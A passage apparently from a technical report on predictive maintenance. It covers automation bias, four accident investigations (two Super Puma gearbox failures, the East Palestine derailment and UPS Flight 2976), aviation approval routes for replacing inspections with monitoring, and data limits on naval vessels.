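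**Rotating manual checks** deal more directly with the absence of alerts, because maintainers inspect components that the predictor hasn't flagged. Suppose a fleet has 200 pumps with green labels and maintainers check 20 a month in rotation, so that every pump is checked within ten months. If four pumps have hidden wear, each month's batch has about a 35% chance of including at least one. With 40 maintainers sharing the work, each also gets six practice inspections a year, mostly on sound pumps. The checks also provide some of the missing feedback on whether green labels are correct.

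No experiment described here tested such rotation in maintenance. The case for it is mostly practical, and opening sound machines can damage them. Fluid samples and external vibration readings are better than dismantling, although they give less practice at recognising wear by eye. The rotation can't replace a required inspection, because ten months between checks is far too long for a fault that develops in weeks.

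**Accountability for the decision process** means judging staff on how they reached a decision rather than on how it turned out. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (correlation 0.66). They reported this feeling afterwards, so some may have been explaining away their mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists accountability as one of the factors that automation bias appears to vary with. Neither source shows that a particular review procedure would work in a hangar.

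Judging engineers by outcomes would probably make the problem worse. If ten engineers each postpone removing a pump, and each delay carries a 1% chance of failure, there is about a 10% chance that at least one pump fails. Punishing the unlucky engineer would teach the other nine that agreeing with the predictor is safest for them, even when they have good evidence against it. A reviewer could instead take a random sample of decisions, including those that turned out well, and ask whether each engineer checked the age of the data, obtained the right test and followed up any conflicting evidence.

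## Learning from accidents in which monitoring gave no effective warning

After a fatal accident, investigators work out what each sensor recorded, who saw it and what they did next. Operators seldom examine an ordinary missed failure this closely, which makes accident reports some of the best evidence of how a warning can fail to reach someone who could have acted on it.

None of the four accidents below involved a machine-learning model that predicted remaining life. The two helicopters and the railway used fixed thresholds and conventional signal analysis, and the cargo aircraft depended on inspection. The accidents provide evidence about the sensors, alerts and decisions that every predictor also depends on, but not about how accurate predictors are.

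### G-REDL: a particle found 36 flying hours before the crash

On 1 April 2009, a Super Puma helicopter registered G-REDL was flying 14 passengers from a North Sea platform to Aberdeen when its main gearbox broke up and the rotor came off. All 16 people on board died. The official UK investigation, *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011), traces the accident to a fatigue crack in one of the gearbox's planet gears. These gears circle a central gear, and each turns on its own roller bearing. The crack probably began in the surface the rollers run on.

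The helicopter's health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) had two ways to detect such damage. Vibration sensors monitored the gearbox, though all the planet gears shared a single sensor. Magnetic chip detectors collected steel particles from the oil, and the system recorded a warning if a particle about 2.3 mm long bridged a gap in the detector for 15 seconds.

On 24 March, the system recorded 667 warnings from the detector nearest the planet gears, but nobody saw them. The data card had not closed down properly, probably because it was full, so the ground software displayed no alerts. The next morning's flights produced 76 more warnings and a visible alert. The operator let the helicopter make its next trip, which produced another 94 warnings, and then took it out of service to investigate. Engineers found nothing on the detector at first, but a later check found one particle, 2.9 mm by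 0.8 mm.

The evidence was confusing. Engineers had replaced the rotor head on 1 March, and particles often turned up after that job. Many of the warnings were 15 or 16 seconds apart, close to the shortest interval the software allowed, so the recording system may have been faulty. A different gear also showed an odd vibration trend, which the manufacturer later traced to an error in the ground software.

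The engineers therefore called the manufacturer, Eurocopter. Its specialist believed the particles came from another part of the gearbox and that the operator had already done the checks in the manual. The engineers believed Eurocopter knew the source, and treated its emailed advice as a complete list of what to do. As a result, nobody followed the manual's instruction to remove the planet-gear module and look for more metal on a ring of magnets beneath it.

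They identified the particle from written descriptions, without photographs. They decided it was silver or cadmium plating, which the work card called "unimportant", when it was a piece of the failing gear. Having made this mistake, they cancelled the gearbox replacement they had already arranged. Cost doesn't obviously explain the cancellation, because the operator leased its gearboxes at a fixed rate per flying hour and could change one early at no extra charge.

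As a precaution, the engineers kept checking the detectors between flights, but they found nothing in the next 31 flying hours. On the last flight, the detector registered metal about three minutes before the first cockpit warning, but this model had no cockpit light for that detector. Less than three seconds before the oil-pressure warning, the co-pilot radioed the company that the helicopter was serviceable.

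The investigators also analysed the vibration data with a learned model of normal vibration, which GE Aviation had built from a fleet of healthy gearboxes. In trials the model had detected faults better than the usual thresholds, but on G-REDL's data it did no better than they did and found no anomaly related to the failed gear. Vibration from a bearing is weak and fades with distance, and in this gearbox the bearings also moved around as they turned. The model was designed to detect anomalies rather than predict remaining life, and some of the bearing data it used was faulty, but this is the closest these cases come to a test of machine learning.

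### LN-OJF: a crack that shed little metal

On 29 April 2016, an EC225 (LN-OJF), a newer helicopter of the same family, lost its rotor near Bergen, killing all 13 people on board. The Accident Investigation Board Norway (AIBN) again found a fatigue fracture in a planet gear. This time, according to AIBN's *Report on the air accident near Turøy, Øygarden municipality, Hordaland county, Norway* (2018), maintainers had checked the chip detectors four times since work on the rotor head in March and found no metal particles. The gearbox vibrated less than the fleet average, with no upward trend.

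The detectors relied on the assumption that a damaged bearing surface would flake and shed plenty of metal long before the gear broke. In LN-OJF, the crack started at a tiny pit, grew below the surface and turned towards the gear's teeth, releasing only a few particles.

In a rig test that the manufacturer, by then called Airbus Helicopters, ran after the G-REDL accident, the chip detectors caught only 12% of the debris. If each particle has a 12% chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one out of n is:

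1 − 0.88^n

The detector has a 99.8% chance of detecting at least one particle from a gear that sheds 50, but only a 47% chance if the gear sheds five. It can therefore be reliable for ordinary flaking and still miss a crack that sheds so few particles more than half the time.

The figure also shows why the 31 hours in which G-REDL's detectors found nothing were weak evidence that its gearbox was sound. Suppose a gear has a 50% chance of being cracked, and that a cracked gear would shed five more particles during extra monitoring. The detectors would have a 53% chance of missing all five, so finding nothing would lower the chance of a crack only from 50% to 35%. G-REDL's detectors probably caught an even smaller share of the debris, because the ring of magnets held some of it back.

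Something similar happened to G-REDN, a sister helicopter, in 2011. Engineers found a few small particles, one of them of gear steel. They monitored the gearbox closely for 25 flying hours and ended these extra checks when no more particles appeared. Three more appeared 87 hours after the first find, and the workshop then discovered five damaged areas on a planet gear.

Investigators recovered several particles of LN-OJF's missing debris from the oil cooler. The cooler's magnetic plug triggered no alarm, and maintainers checked it only at oil changes, typically every 800 flight hours. The rig had no standard cooler, so the test hadn't revealed that the cooler trapped the largest particles.

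### Why the first crash did not prevent the second

Jarvis and Sleight had suggested that a crack might stay undetectable until it reached the surface, and recommended another way to detect damage, such as oil analysis. (The manufacturer had stopped supporting laboratory oil analysis in 1986, partly because it led to unjustified removals.) Airbus Helicopters replied that magnetic plugs or chip detectors were "sufficient to ensure flight safety". Operators removed the ring of magnets, but the rig test was delayed, and its results were not analysed until 2016.

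The service record made this response look reasonable. From 2001 to 2016, the fleet had six other cases of flaking on the same bearing surface, and chip detectors caught all six. Investigators could blame the one fatal miss, G-REDL, on the magnets and on human error. But in all six cases the damage shed enough metal to notice, so they gave no assurance that the detectors would catch damage that shed less. The tests described earlier had the same problem, with an average score that hid the unfamiliar fan fault.

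Better evidence was available in the workshops, which rejected most planet gears before they reached their intended operating life, often for damage. As far as AIBN could establish, the manufacturer did not cut open any of the gears scrapped at overhaul between the two accidents. Doing so might have shown that cracks could run below the surface.

Airbus Helicopters later cut the gears' service life, most recently to 1,100 flight hours. The 1,100-hour limit would have retired LN-OJF's gear, which had run for 1,343 hours. Some risk remains, because one of the flaking gears had run for only 531 hours.

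### East Palestine: three readings in 30 miles

On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. Thirty-eight cars came off the track, and 11 of them carried toxic chemicals. Detectors beside the track had measured the bearing's temperature three times, as WHYY's *Here's the most thorough explanation yet for the train derailment* describes:

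| Detector | Distance from the previous one | Temperature above the surrounding air |
|---|---|---|
| First | – | 38°F |
| Second, at Salem | 11 miles | 103°F |
| Third, at East Palestine | 19 miles | 253°F |

The Salem detector didn't measure the temperature accurately. Video showed a fire under the car as it passed through the town, according to Fortune (2024). The detector's reading triggered only a non-critical alert.

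The alert went to one analyst, who was working from home and monitoring every detector on Norfolk Southern's network. The Los Angeles Times' *Rail company botched decision to blow open vinyl chloride cars in Ohio* (2024) reported that he had no formal lunch or toilet breaks and did not see the alert. Even if he had seen it, the railway's rules would not have required action after one elevated reading. Norfolk Southern has since put two people on duty, but more staff wouldn't have stopped this train unless the rules had changed too.

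The crew received no hot-bearing warning until the train reached the third detector, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's statement *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio*. If the train was travelling at 45 miles an hour, a warning at Salem would have given the crew about 25 more minutes.

The detectors were also too far apart for a bearing that deteriorated this fast. If it began to overheat between the first two detectors, it took roughly 19 to 30 miles to go from detectable heating to failure (the P-F interval). ABS's rule of thumb of checking at least twice in every P-F interval would put detectors no more than about 10 to 15 miles apart, but the gap after Salem was 19 miles.

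A rule based on the trend might have worked where the threshold didn't. The bearing's temperature rose by 65°F over the 11 miles before Salem. Extending that rise in a straight line gives about 215°F at the third detector, which is lower than the actual 253°F but much more alarming than the 103°F that the analyst's screen would have shown.

Such a rule would also stop some trains with undamaged bearings. A train of 150 cars has about 1,200 wheel bearings. If one undamaged bearing in 10,000 showed a similar rise between detectors, about 11% of trains would trigger a false alert. The railway would have to test the rule on its own records, and perhaps slow a suspect train before stopping it.

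Roll Call (2024) reported that US railways install these detectors voluntarily and choose their own alarm thresholds. The NTSB recommended federal rules on both the detectors and the response to their warnings. According to Progressive Railroading, the Federal Railroad Administration, the US rail safety regulator, concluded that Norfolk Southern's procedures and inadequate staffing for passing on the data may have contributed to the accident.

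### UPS Flight 2976: an inspection nobody required

UPS Flight 2976 is a reason not to conclude from these three accidents that operators should trust scheduled inspections more than monitoring. In November 2025, an engine came off the MD-11 freighter as it accelerated for take-off at Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground.

The failed parts were in the mount that holds the engine to the wing. They included a steel bearing and the lugs, the metal fittings that secure the engine. The bearing sits so deep in the structure that mechanics can hardly check it without removing the engine. Boeing had recommended detailed inspections years earlier, but UPS never required them, according to documents the NTSB released on 1 July 2026 (Funk, 2026, *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew off*).

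UPS told investigators that it hadn't required the inspections because Boeing had wrongly advised that a failed bearing would not endanger the aircraft. At hearings in May 2026, Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged that they had not realised a failing bearing could lead to the lugs breaking. Aviation Week's *MD-11 Crash* (2026) also describes flaws in a Boeing safety analysis. As of July, the NTSB had not determined the cause, and Funk reported that the agency's final report might not appear until late 2026 or early 2027.

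A life predictor probably wouldn't have helped here, because an operator that believes a bearing's failure is harmless has little reason to pay for a sensor or a model. The same mistake kept the inspection out of the maintenance programme.

Even a required inspection can come too late if a crack grows faster than engineers expected. Suppose they believe that a crack takes 6,000 flights to grow from detectable to dangerous, and they schedule inspections every 3,000 flights so that each crack is inspected at least twice. If loads are 30% higher than they assumed, a crack that follows the growth law described earlier would take only about 2,100 flights to grow from detectable to dangerous. About 30% of such cracks would become dangerous before the next inspection, even if maintainers followed the schedule.

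### Where the warnings were lost

| | G-REDL | LN-OJF | East Palestine | UPS 2976 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Planet gear | Planet gear | Wheel bearing | Engine-mount bearing and lugs |
| Measurements | Vibration, metal in the oil | Vibration, metal in the oil | Temperature at three points | Condition of the bearing, but only in a detailed inspection |
| What staff saw | One particle, many warnings and a misleading vibration trend | Nothing abnormal | Nothing before the third detector | Advice that failure would not endanger the aircraft |
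| Decision | Keep flying, with extra checks | No decision to make | None before the third detector | Not to require the inspection |
| Main failed link | Interpreting the particle | Detecting the crack | Alert rules and handling | Judging the consequences of failure |
| Other failed links | Display of the first alerts, communication with the manufacturer | Follow-up to G-REDL | Inaccurate sensor, distance between detectors | Still under investigation |

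Several links failed in each of the first three cases, so fixing only one might not have prevented the accident. If the ground software had displayed G-REDL's first 667 warnings, for example, the engineers would have started work a day earlier but might still have misidentified the particle.

### What carries over to learned predictors

Sensors that cannot detect a fault are the clearest problem that would also affect AI prediction, because no amount of training reveals a crack that leaves no trace in the data. Before relying on a predictor for a dangerous fault, engineers should create that fault in a part on a test rig, with the part installed as it would be in service, and confirm that the readings change. LN-OJF's oil cooler shows why the rig has to match the real machine.

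There were also very few fractures to learn from. Before the LN-OJF accident, the fleet had recorded one fractured planet gear since 2001, and that gear's vibration data gave no usable warning. (An earlier type of Puma crashed in Brunei in 1980 after a similar fracture, killing 12 people, but staff had found metal in the oil for weeks and misread the limit on how much was acceptable.) A network trained on the other damaged gears would have learned to associate danger with plenty of debris, the same wrong assumption the designers had made.

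A good predictor might make ambiguous evidence easier to act on, but it would not remove the ambiguity. G-REDL's engineers tried to decide whether the particle was important. Suppose that 49 of 50 similar particles in past records had proved harmless. An engineer could reasonably conclude that this one was harmless too. A calibrated predictor would give a 2% chance that a gear was failing, and if the operator's limit for a fatal failure were 0.1%, the operator would have to remove the gearbox. But this works only if workshops have examined the past particles and gearboxes. If engineers had only labelled the particles "plating", as they did here, the predictor would repeat their mistake.

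Responsibility becomes harder to divide as more organisations handle the data. G-REDL's operator and manufacturer each wrongly assumed that the other had certain information or had done certain work. A software vendor would add a third party, whose staff might know even less about what the maintainer had found. After the accident, the operator began to require written confirmation of technical calls, with details of the findings and the manual sections used. The same kind of record would be useful when a prediction is disputed and would help to settle who was liable.

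Slow escalation would use up a predictor's warning time just as easily. The East Palestine derailment suggests two tests before a system goes into service. The first is to send a test alert at the busiest time of the week and measure how long it takes to reach someone who can stop the machine. The second is to check that the rules require that person to act.

### What does not carry over

Some of the weaknesses came from older technology. In G-REDL's monitoring system, only about 19% of the vibration indicators could trigger an alert, and none of those measured bearings. A learned model can combine all the indicators, compare one gearbox with others in the fleet and use trends that fixed thresholds don't capture. This approach revealed nothing in G-REDL's data, but it could well have helped at East Palestine, where the readings rose sharply.

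The four investigations also can't show how often learned predictors would fail in the ways described earlier, such as after retraining, on an unfamiliar fault or because staff had stopped checking. Nor can they show how often monitoring works, because accident reports leave out the gearboxes that maintainers removed in time. Jarvis and Sleight describe HUMS as a significant safety improvement for helicopters, and the chip detectors did catch those six flaking gears.

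### Why a clean record would prove little

No investigator blamed any of these accidents on an AI life predictor. Even if the same were true of every accident on record, it would be weak evidence that such predictors are safe.

One reason is that serious failures are rare even in a flawed design. The Super Puma family had two planet-gear fractures in about 1.3 million flight hours between 2001 and 2016, or about 1.6 per million hours. At that rate, a fleet has about a one-in-five chance of flying a million hours without a fracture. If predictors replaced inspections of a critical part and a million flight hours passed without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as three per million hours, at 95% confidence, which is nearly twice the rate of the Super Puma fractures. Seven years passed between the G-REDL and LN-OJF accidents, and the fleet was exposed to the same type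 of failure throughout.

Predictors have also had little chance to cause an accident on their own, because most monitoring functions in service only give advice or trigger extra work. The required inspections continue and can catch what a predictor misses, so the accident record can't show what would happen if operators cancelled those inspections.

Investigators might not name prediction software as a cause even when it contributed to an accident. In the G-REDL accident, they listed the fractured gear as the cause, and the handling of a metal particle found earlier and the weak detection methods as contributory factors. A crash after a wrong life forecast could likewise be recorded as a fatigue fracture, with the software mentioned only deep in the report. If nobody saved the forecast and the software version, investigators might not be able to tell what staff had seen.

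A clean record would be stronger evidence if operators published how many flight hours each predictor had covered, which required tasks it had replaced and how many failures it had missed. The misses that inspections caught in time would be especially useful, because they far outnumber accidents and the failed parts are still available to examine.

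## Getting approval in aviation to replace inspections with predictions

An airline can follow a predictor's advice without asking a regulator, as long as it keeps doing its required maintenance. It needs approval if it wants to drop a required inspection because the predictor seems to make it unnecessary. The manufacturer and the airline first have to work out how the monitoring could fail and what would happen if it did.

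### Hazard analysis

In February 2019, ReMAP, an EU research project on condition-based maintenance, held a workshop with ten specialists from KLM's airlines and maintenance company, including engineers, data analysts, a planner, a pilot and safety managers. The organisers asked for as many hazards as possible and banned criticism during the session. *Hazards and Safety Barriers related with CBM technologies* (Bieber, Lee and Mitici, 2020) reports that the workshop produced a raw list of 150 hazards, insights and obstacles.

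Lee, Mitici and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Emerging Challenges for Data-Driven Predictive Aircraft Maintenance*, reduced the list to 41 distinct hazards. Twenty of them arise only with predictive maintenance:

- Ten concern the team that handles the data. Readings may be missing, wrong or late, and predictions may be wrong, unclear or too late to use. The specialists considered wrong predictions the most critical hazard.
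- Eight concern the engineers who turn predictions into tasks. They may overlook an alert, misread it, distrust a correct one or accept a wrong one without checking.
- Two concern maintainers, who may make more mistakes because they have more tasks, or inspect less carefully because they trust the monitoring.

The last group is probably too small because no maintainers attended. The engineers spoke for them, since the organisers expected maintainers' work to change little. Bieber and colleagues also found that the specialists had trouble imagining the hazards of technology they hadn't yet used, and therefore added 40 technical hazards from regulators' and industry documents, such as a sensor that takes readings too rarely or having no procedure for when the monitoring stops working.

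Several of these hazards combined in April 2017, when a Boeing 787 flying from London to Delhi lost cabin pressure and had to make an emergency descent. Maintainers had changed a part in its right air-conditioning system 11 days earlier, and the monitoring system then reported a leak. Nine days before the flight, staff scheduled a leak check with a deadline 15 days away. The alert came back on all 15 flights that followed, but nobody brought the check forward. The operator later told investigators that its system had just over 1,200 maintenance alerts, that some went off for no good reason, and that staff had come to doubt this one.

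On the morning of the flight, an engineer switched off the left air-conditioning system, as the minimum equipment list allowed. The paperwork included the leak check for the right system, but the engineer wasn't required to read it. The right system then failed in flight. Flying with one system off makes sense only if the other one works, so a hazard analysis should consider the two systems together, including whether an open alert on one ought to stop staff from switching off its backup.

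After listing the hazards, analysts rate them. Bieber and colleagues suggest a scheme with four ways for monitoring to fail. If the monitored component's own failure would be "major", meaning that it significantly reduces the safety margin, the ratings are:

| Monitoring failure | What happens | Suggested severity |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Staff get an alert about a sound component | Below minor |
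| Late | The alert is correct but leaves too little time for the work | Below minor, but worse than spurious |
| Lost | No alert comes before the component fails | Major if the crew wouldn't notice the failure, otherwise the same as late |
| Erroneous | The alert is correct but leads to the wrong repair | Major |

The scheme covers alerts that call for immediate action, and Bieber and colleagues left forecasts of later failure for future work. It therefore has no rating for an overestimate of remaining life. Such an overestimate is probably closest to a lost alert, because staff see no reason to act until it is too late.

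For a fault that never reaches the alert threshold, they first suggest keeping the human inspection but doing it less often. A second algorithm running in parallel could also help, though it would also miss anything the sensors can't detect.

### The US route

The FAA circular on health monitoring, published in 2022 and editorially updated in December 2025, describes one acceptable way to get approval. It is guidance and isn't itself legally binding, so an airline may propose another way. An airline that chooses the circular's method should follow it in all important respects, and the regulations behind it still apply.

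The first step is to have the monitoring system "certified for credit", which means the regulator approves its design for a stated use in maintenance. The design approval holder classifies the system by what would happen if the monitored equipment failed. Tyre-pressure software is therefore classified by the effects of a tyre failure, even if it only displays numbers. If the monitoring meets a mandatory requirement, such as an airworthiness limitation, the classification defaults to "critical".

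The classification then determines how often the aircraft must send data, how long an interruption can last and how secure the data must be. The ground computers must be as accurate and reliable as the rest of the chain, although most are ordinary commercial products. Bieber and colleagues describe one way to check these computers, which is to compare their results with actual inspections until the two agree over a large amount of data.

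The airline then needs an authorisation called D302, which the FAA adds to the airline's operating specifications. The airline must tell its FAA office at least 90 days before it intends to use the monitoring for credit. Its submission names the aircraft, the approved monitoring system, the intended use and the department in charge. The airline can hire the manufacturer or another company to run the programme but remains responsible for it.

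Everyone involved needs training, from data analysts to maintainers. They have to know which uses of the data count for maintenance credit and which are only advice. The two are easy to confuse when only some aircraft in the fleet have the approved system. They also have to know when missing data means going back to the manual task. An airline that cancels an inspection therefore still needs the tools and skills to do it.

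The FAA also wants to learn about mistakes. Most airlines already have a programme for checking whether their maintenance works, and they should connect the monitoring to it. Operators that don't need such a programme should have a way to report two kinds of event to the FAA and the design approval holder:

- The system missed a fault that it was certified to detect, and maintenance confirmed the fault.
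- The system detected a fault that workshop tests didn't confirm.

These reports could provide much of the evidence that a single airline lacks. But they include a missed fault only if somebody finds it, and fewer people look for faults once the inspection is dropped.

The circular completely rules out substituting monitoring for a "required inspection item". These items are maintenance jobs that could endanger the aircraft if done badly or with the wrong part, so a second qualified person must inspect the work. The ban doesn't cover every inspection in the maintenance schedule.

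### How MSG-3 admits monitoring

MSG-3, the method behind airliners' maintenance schedules, originally had two levels of analysis. Analysts judge the consequences of each failure at Level 1 and choose a task to deal with it at Level 2. In three papers, the international board of regulators added a third level, at which the manufacturer decides whether monitoring can replace that task. Issue Paper 180 introduced the idea in 2018. Issue Paper 197 (2021) clarified which features certification staff must approve, and Issue Paper 211 (2023) covered how to judge whether the monitoring is effective.

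Rajamani gives the example of an engine whose magnetic chip detectors need inspection every 100 flight hours. The manufacturer adds a sensor that continuously measures metal debris in the oil. It could then drop the inspection altogether, or choose a hybrid task that combines the sensor with an inspection every 500 hours, which eliminates four out of five inspections.

The remaining inspection can catch many of the failing bearings that the sensor misses. If debris appears 300 hours before a bearing fails, an inspection every 500 hours has a 60% chance of falling within that period. Suppose the sensor misses 10% of failing bearings and the inspection always finds any debris present. The hybrid then misses only 4% of failing bearings, compared with 10% if the manufacturer drops the inspection.

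MSG-3 has one category for failures that threaten safety directly and another for hidden failures that threaten it in combination with a second failure. The Issue Paper 180 examples that Bieber and colleagues discuss, including a brake-wear sensor and a hydraulic fluid indicator, belong to a third category, for hidden failures that don't affect safety. They are therefore a poor guide to what a safety task would need.

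According to Rajamani, MSG-3 accepts monitoring only as a full or partial replacement for a conventional task. If no conventional task can keep the aircraft safe, Level 2 calls for a redesign, and there is nothing for monitoring to replace. A Level 3 analysis also wouldn't remove the mandatory life limits on parts such as turbine discs. An airline can't make the substitution itself, because the manufacturer makes that choice.

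### What the SAE standards add

The FAA circular and MSG-3 do not specify how to design a monitoring system that qualifies for approval. SAE, the engineering standards body, published ARP5987A in 2024 to help engine makers decide how rigorously to develop and check their monitoring software. ARP7122, the 2025 standard on airworthiness credit, extends this approach to the whole aircraft and should soon replace ARP5987A.

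ARP7122 reduces the design problem to nine questions. The first is whether monitoring is justified. The next six cover the design, including how to measure success and what protects the aircraft if the monitoring fails. The last two cover documentation, upkeep and continued checking in service. Engineers still need older standards to answer many of these questions, and Rajamani calls the document a roadmap rather than detailed instructions.

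Its main addition is a way to approve monitoring that never had a conventional task to replace. If the engine maker in Rajamani's example includes the debris sensor from the start, the sensor doesn't replace any inspections, so SAE uses the term "airworthiness credit" instead of "maintenance credit". But without those inspections, there is no independent check on the sensor during the engine's first years in service, so more of the evidence has to come from test rigs or similar engines.

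### European rules for AI

The FAA circular doesn't cover machine learning, which doesn't fit the usual way of approving aviation software. Engineers normally write down what the software must do and check the code against each requirement. A network trained on brake data has no written requirement for every combination of temperature, speed and braking force. Its behaviour comes from the data, and there is far too much of it for anyone to review line by line.

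EASA's answer is learning assurance, which means checking how developers chose the data, trained and tested the network, and turned it into the software that runs in service. Bieber and colleagues give an example of a problem these checks should find: a predictor trained only on flights over Europe may give late warnings, or none, in a region with different temperatures and humidity.

EASA also sorts AI into four levels according to its relationship with the human user. The maintenance examples here are illustrations:

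| Level | What the AI does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Sorts sensor records for an archive |
| 1 | Helps a person to decide | Estimates remaining brake life for a planner |
| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Books a brake change that a planner can cancel |
| 3 | Works with little or no human intervention at the time | Books the change with no planner watching |

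A low-level system can still be risky. For example, a Level 1 predictor that advises a planner about a main bearing could contribute to an accident, while Level 3 software that orders cabin fans could not. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA proposes to also consider safety impact when deciding how much assurance a system needs.

In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) proposes when software tools used by approved organisations should need qualification, a formal demonstration that they are fit for their purpose. Under the proposal, a tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on unverified output in safety-related work, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

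This could surprise an airline whose maintainers test every component that a predictor flags. They have verified the alerts, but not the healthy ratings that the predictor gave to hundreds of other components. If the airline has stopped inspecting those components, it is relying on unverified output, and the predictor would probably need qualification.

These rules aren't final. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace, EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to each field of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists the continuing airworthiness regulation, which governs maintenance, among those EASA intends to amend. In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper for comment. The draft adds Level 3 systems and techniques such as reinforcement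 learning, in which software learns by trial and error. In September 2026, EASA still described both NPA 2025-07 and Issue 03 as proposals.

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that new aviation rules on AI safety components must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first attempt to turn them into aviation specifications.

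Lawmakers have since changed the timetable through an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). According to the European Parliament, the high-risk obligations will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for safety components covered by sector-specific EU laws. An airline's predictor may not have to comply by the second date, because in aviation the obligations should arrive mainly through EASA's own rules. A predictor that only gives advice may not even count as a safety component.

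### A brake-wear check, from hazard analysis to service

Suppose an airliner's brakes last about 1,000 landings, so each landing uses 0.1% of the permitted wear. Every 50 landings, a maintainer checks each brake's wear pin, which gets shorter as the brake wears. The manufacturer wants an electronic wear sensor to replace most of these checks.

Getting approval starts with identifying the hazards. A false alert leads to a needless visit to the aircraft. The worst case is a brake sensor whose reading sticks at 30%, because the brake could wear out while everyone believes it has hundreds of landings left. Software can catch this fairly easily, since a working sensor's reading should fall by about two percentage points every 20 landings.

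The manufacturer then has the system certified for credit, with an alert when 2% of the brake's wear remains. That leaves 20 landings, or four days for an aircraft that makes five flights a day. Data can't be missing for that long, because if the last reading was just above 2%, the brake could be worn out 20 landings later without an alert. A limit of ten landings without data would leave about ten more to check the pin by hand.

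At Level 3 of MSG-3, the manufacturer chooses a hybrid task that combines a sensor reading after every flight with a pin check every 250 landings. The airline adopts this task, writes the procedures into its manual, trains its staff and gives the FAA 90 days' notice. It also changes its work cards, because a brake that has triggered an alert may look normal to the maintainer removing it.

Once the airline has its D302 authorisation, it may want to act before the approved alert. The FAA gives the example of an airline that removes brakes at 5% instead of 2% to avoid extra repair costs. In this case, that would give the airline 30 more landings, or six days, to plan the work. The brake isn't faulty at 5%, so the early alert is a business decision. Lowering the approved alert from 2% to 1% would halve the remaining margin to ten landings and require evidence under the FAA's rules for extending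 maintenance limits.

If the airline lists brake replacement as a required inspection item, a second person must inspect each new brake after a maintainer fits it, even if the sensor reads 100%.

No prediction has been needed so far, because the sensor measures wear directly. Bieber and colleagues point out that hazards in the analysis stage may not apply when monitoring replaces a simple reading such as brake wear or tyre pressure. A learned model could add a forecast, for example that the brake will reach 2% in 40 landings on the airline's present routes. As long as the 2% alert stays in force, the forecast is only planning advice, and an error would mainly cause a badly timed brake change.

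The requirements change if the airline wants to rely on the forecast itself, for example by letting an aircraft fly 40 landings without sending any data. A new route with shorter runways could then wear the brake faster than the model predicts, and the airline would have no readings to reveal it. The manufacturer would need a new hazard analysis and the kind of evidence described in the section on testing, showing how often the forecasts overestimate the brake's remaining life. In Europe, it would probably also need to meet the learning assurance requirements once they are final.

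### Whether the rules are still the obstacle

People in the industry have long complained that certification keeps health monitoring out of commercial aircraft. Rajamani agrees that it has been a barrier, partly because no existing guidance covered systems split between the aircraft and the ground. But he argued in 2025 that the FAA circular, the new MSG-3 level and the SAE standards have largely filled that gap, so it is now harder to claim that regulators oppose the technology.

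He has an interest in this conclusion because he is a senior figure in SAE's standards work and took part in developing ARP5987A and ARP7122. He acknowledges that the more detailed instructions SAE's committees are working on will take a while, and that companies still have to justify the cost and prove that the system is safe. The documents show that a route exists, but not how many airlines have completed it. A count of D302 authorisations, with the tasks that each one replaced, would be better evidence.

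Lee and colleagues draw three main challenges from the KLM workshop: unreliable monitoring and algorithms, poor communication between teams, and lack of trust. Looser regulation wouldn't solve any of them. The workshop also identified 21 obstacles to developing and approving the technology, but many were about who would do what and which skills staff would need.

Cost may be a bigger obstacle than approval for simple tasks. In the brake example, if a pin check takes ten minutes per aircraft, a fleet of 50 spends about 300 hours a year on these checks. At $100 an hour, that is $30,000, which would hardly pay for someone to run the monitoring programme. A manufacturer could spread the cost of certification over 1,000 aircraft, but each airline would still have to pay for its own procedures and training. Most of the benefit would probably come from avoiding delays, and an airline can get much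 of that benefit by using the predictions as advice, which needs no approval.

The complaint is stronger for a learned predictor that would replace a safety inspection. In Europe, the AI rules that such a predictor would have to meet are still in draft, so a manufacturer that starts work now can't be sure what evidence EASA will accept. Even once the rules are final, the manufacturer would have to show that the predictor rarely misses a failure that has hardly ever happened.

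## Deciding how far to use predictions on warships and submarines

A good forecast of remaining life would be very valuable to a submarine crew. A submarine on patrol may be weeks from a dry dock, and its crew may be unable to ask for advice without revealing where they are, whereas an airliner with a pump that may be failing is usually back on the ground within hours. But navies have less data than airlines to build such a forecast with.

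### Why forecasts are harder at sea

Chrumka's *The Royal Navy and a modern approach to condition-based monitoring* gives an engineer officer's view from HMS Defender, a Type 45 destroyer. The Royal Navy planned 12 of these ships but cut the number to six. With two main gas turbines each, the class has only 12 engines. If each engine had a particular failure once in ten years, the navy would see 1.2 cases a year and would need 50 years to collect the 60 failures used in the trial described earlier.

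Engines can also run for the same number of hours under very different loads. The Type 45's turbines have had problems in hot climates and after long periods at low power, but the navy schedules tasks such as engine washing by hours run. Chrumka prefers the method of the engine maker Caterpillar, which bases most maintenance intervals on fuel burned. That would account for hard use, but it would miss the damage from running at low power, when an engine burns little fuel. A collision or underwater explosion can also suddenly damage a gearbox in good condition, much as a bird strike damages a fan blade.

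Some of the data is wrong before any software processes it. Technicians collect many vibration readings with a hand-held probe, and the result depends on how they angle and press it. Analysts ashore have received recordings, supposedly from different machines, that were identical and taken within minutes of each other. Chrumka suspects that someone took them all from the same pump. If readings from one healthy pump are recorded for six pumps, even a perfect predictor will rate all six as healthy.

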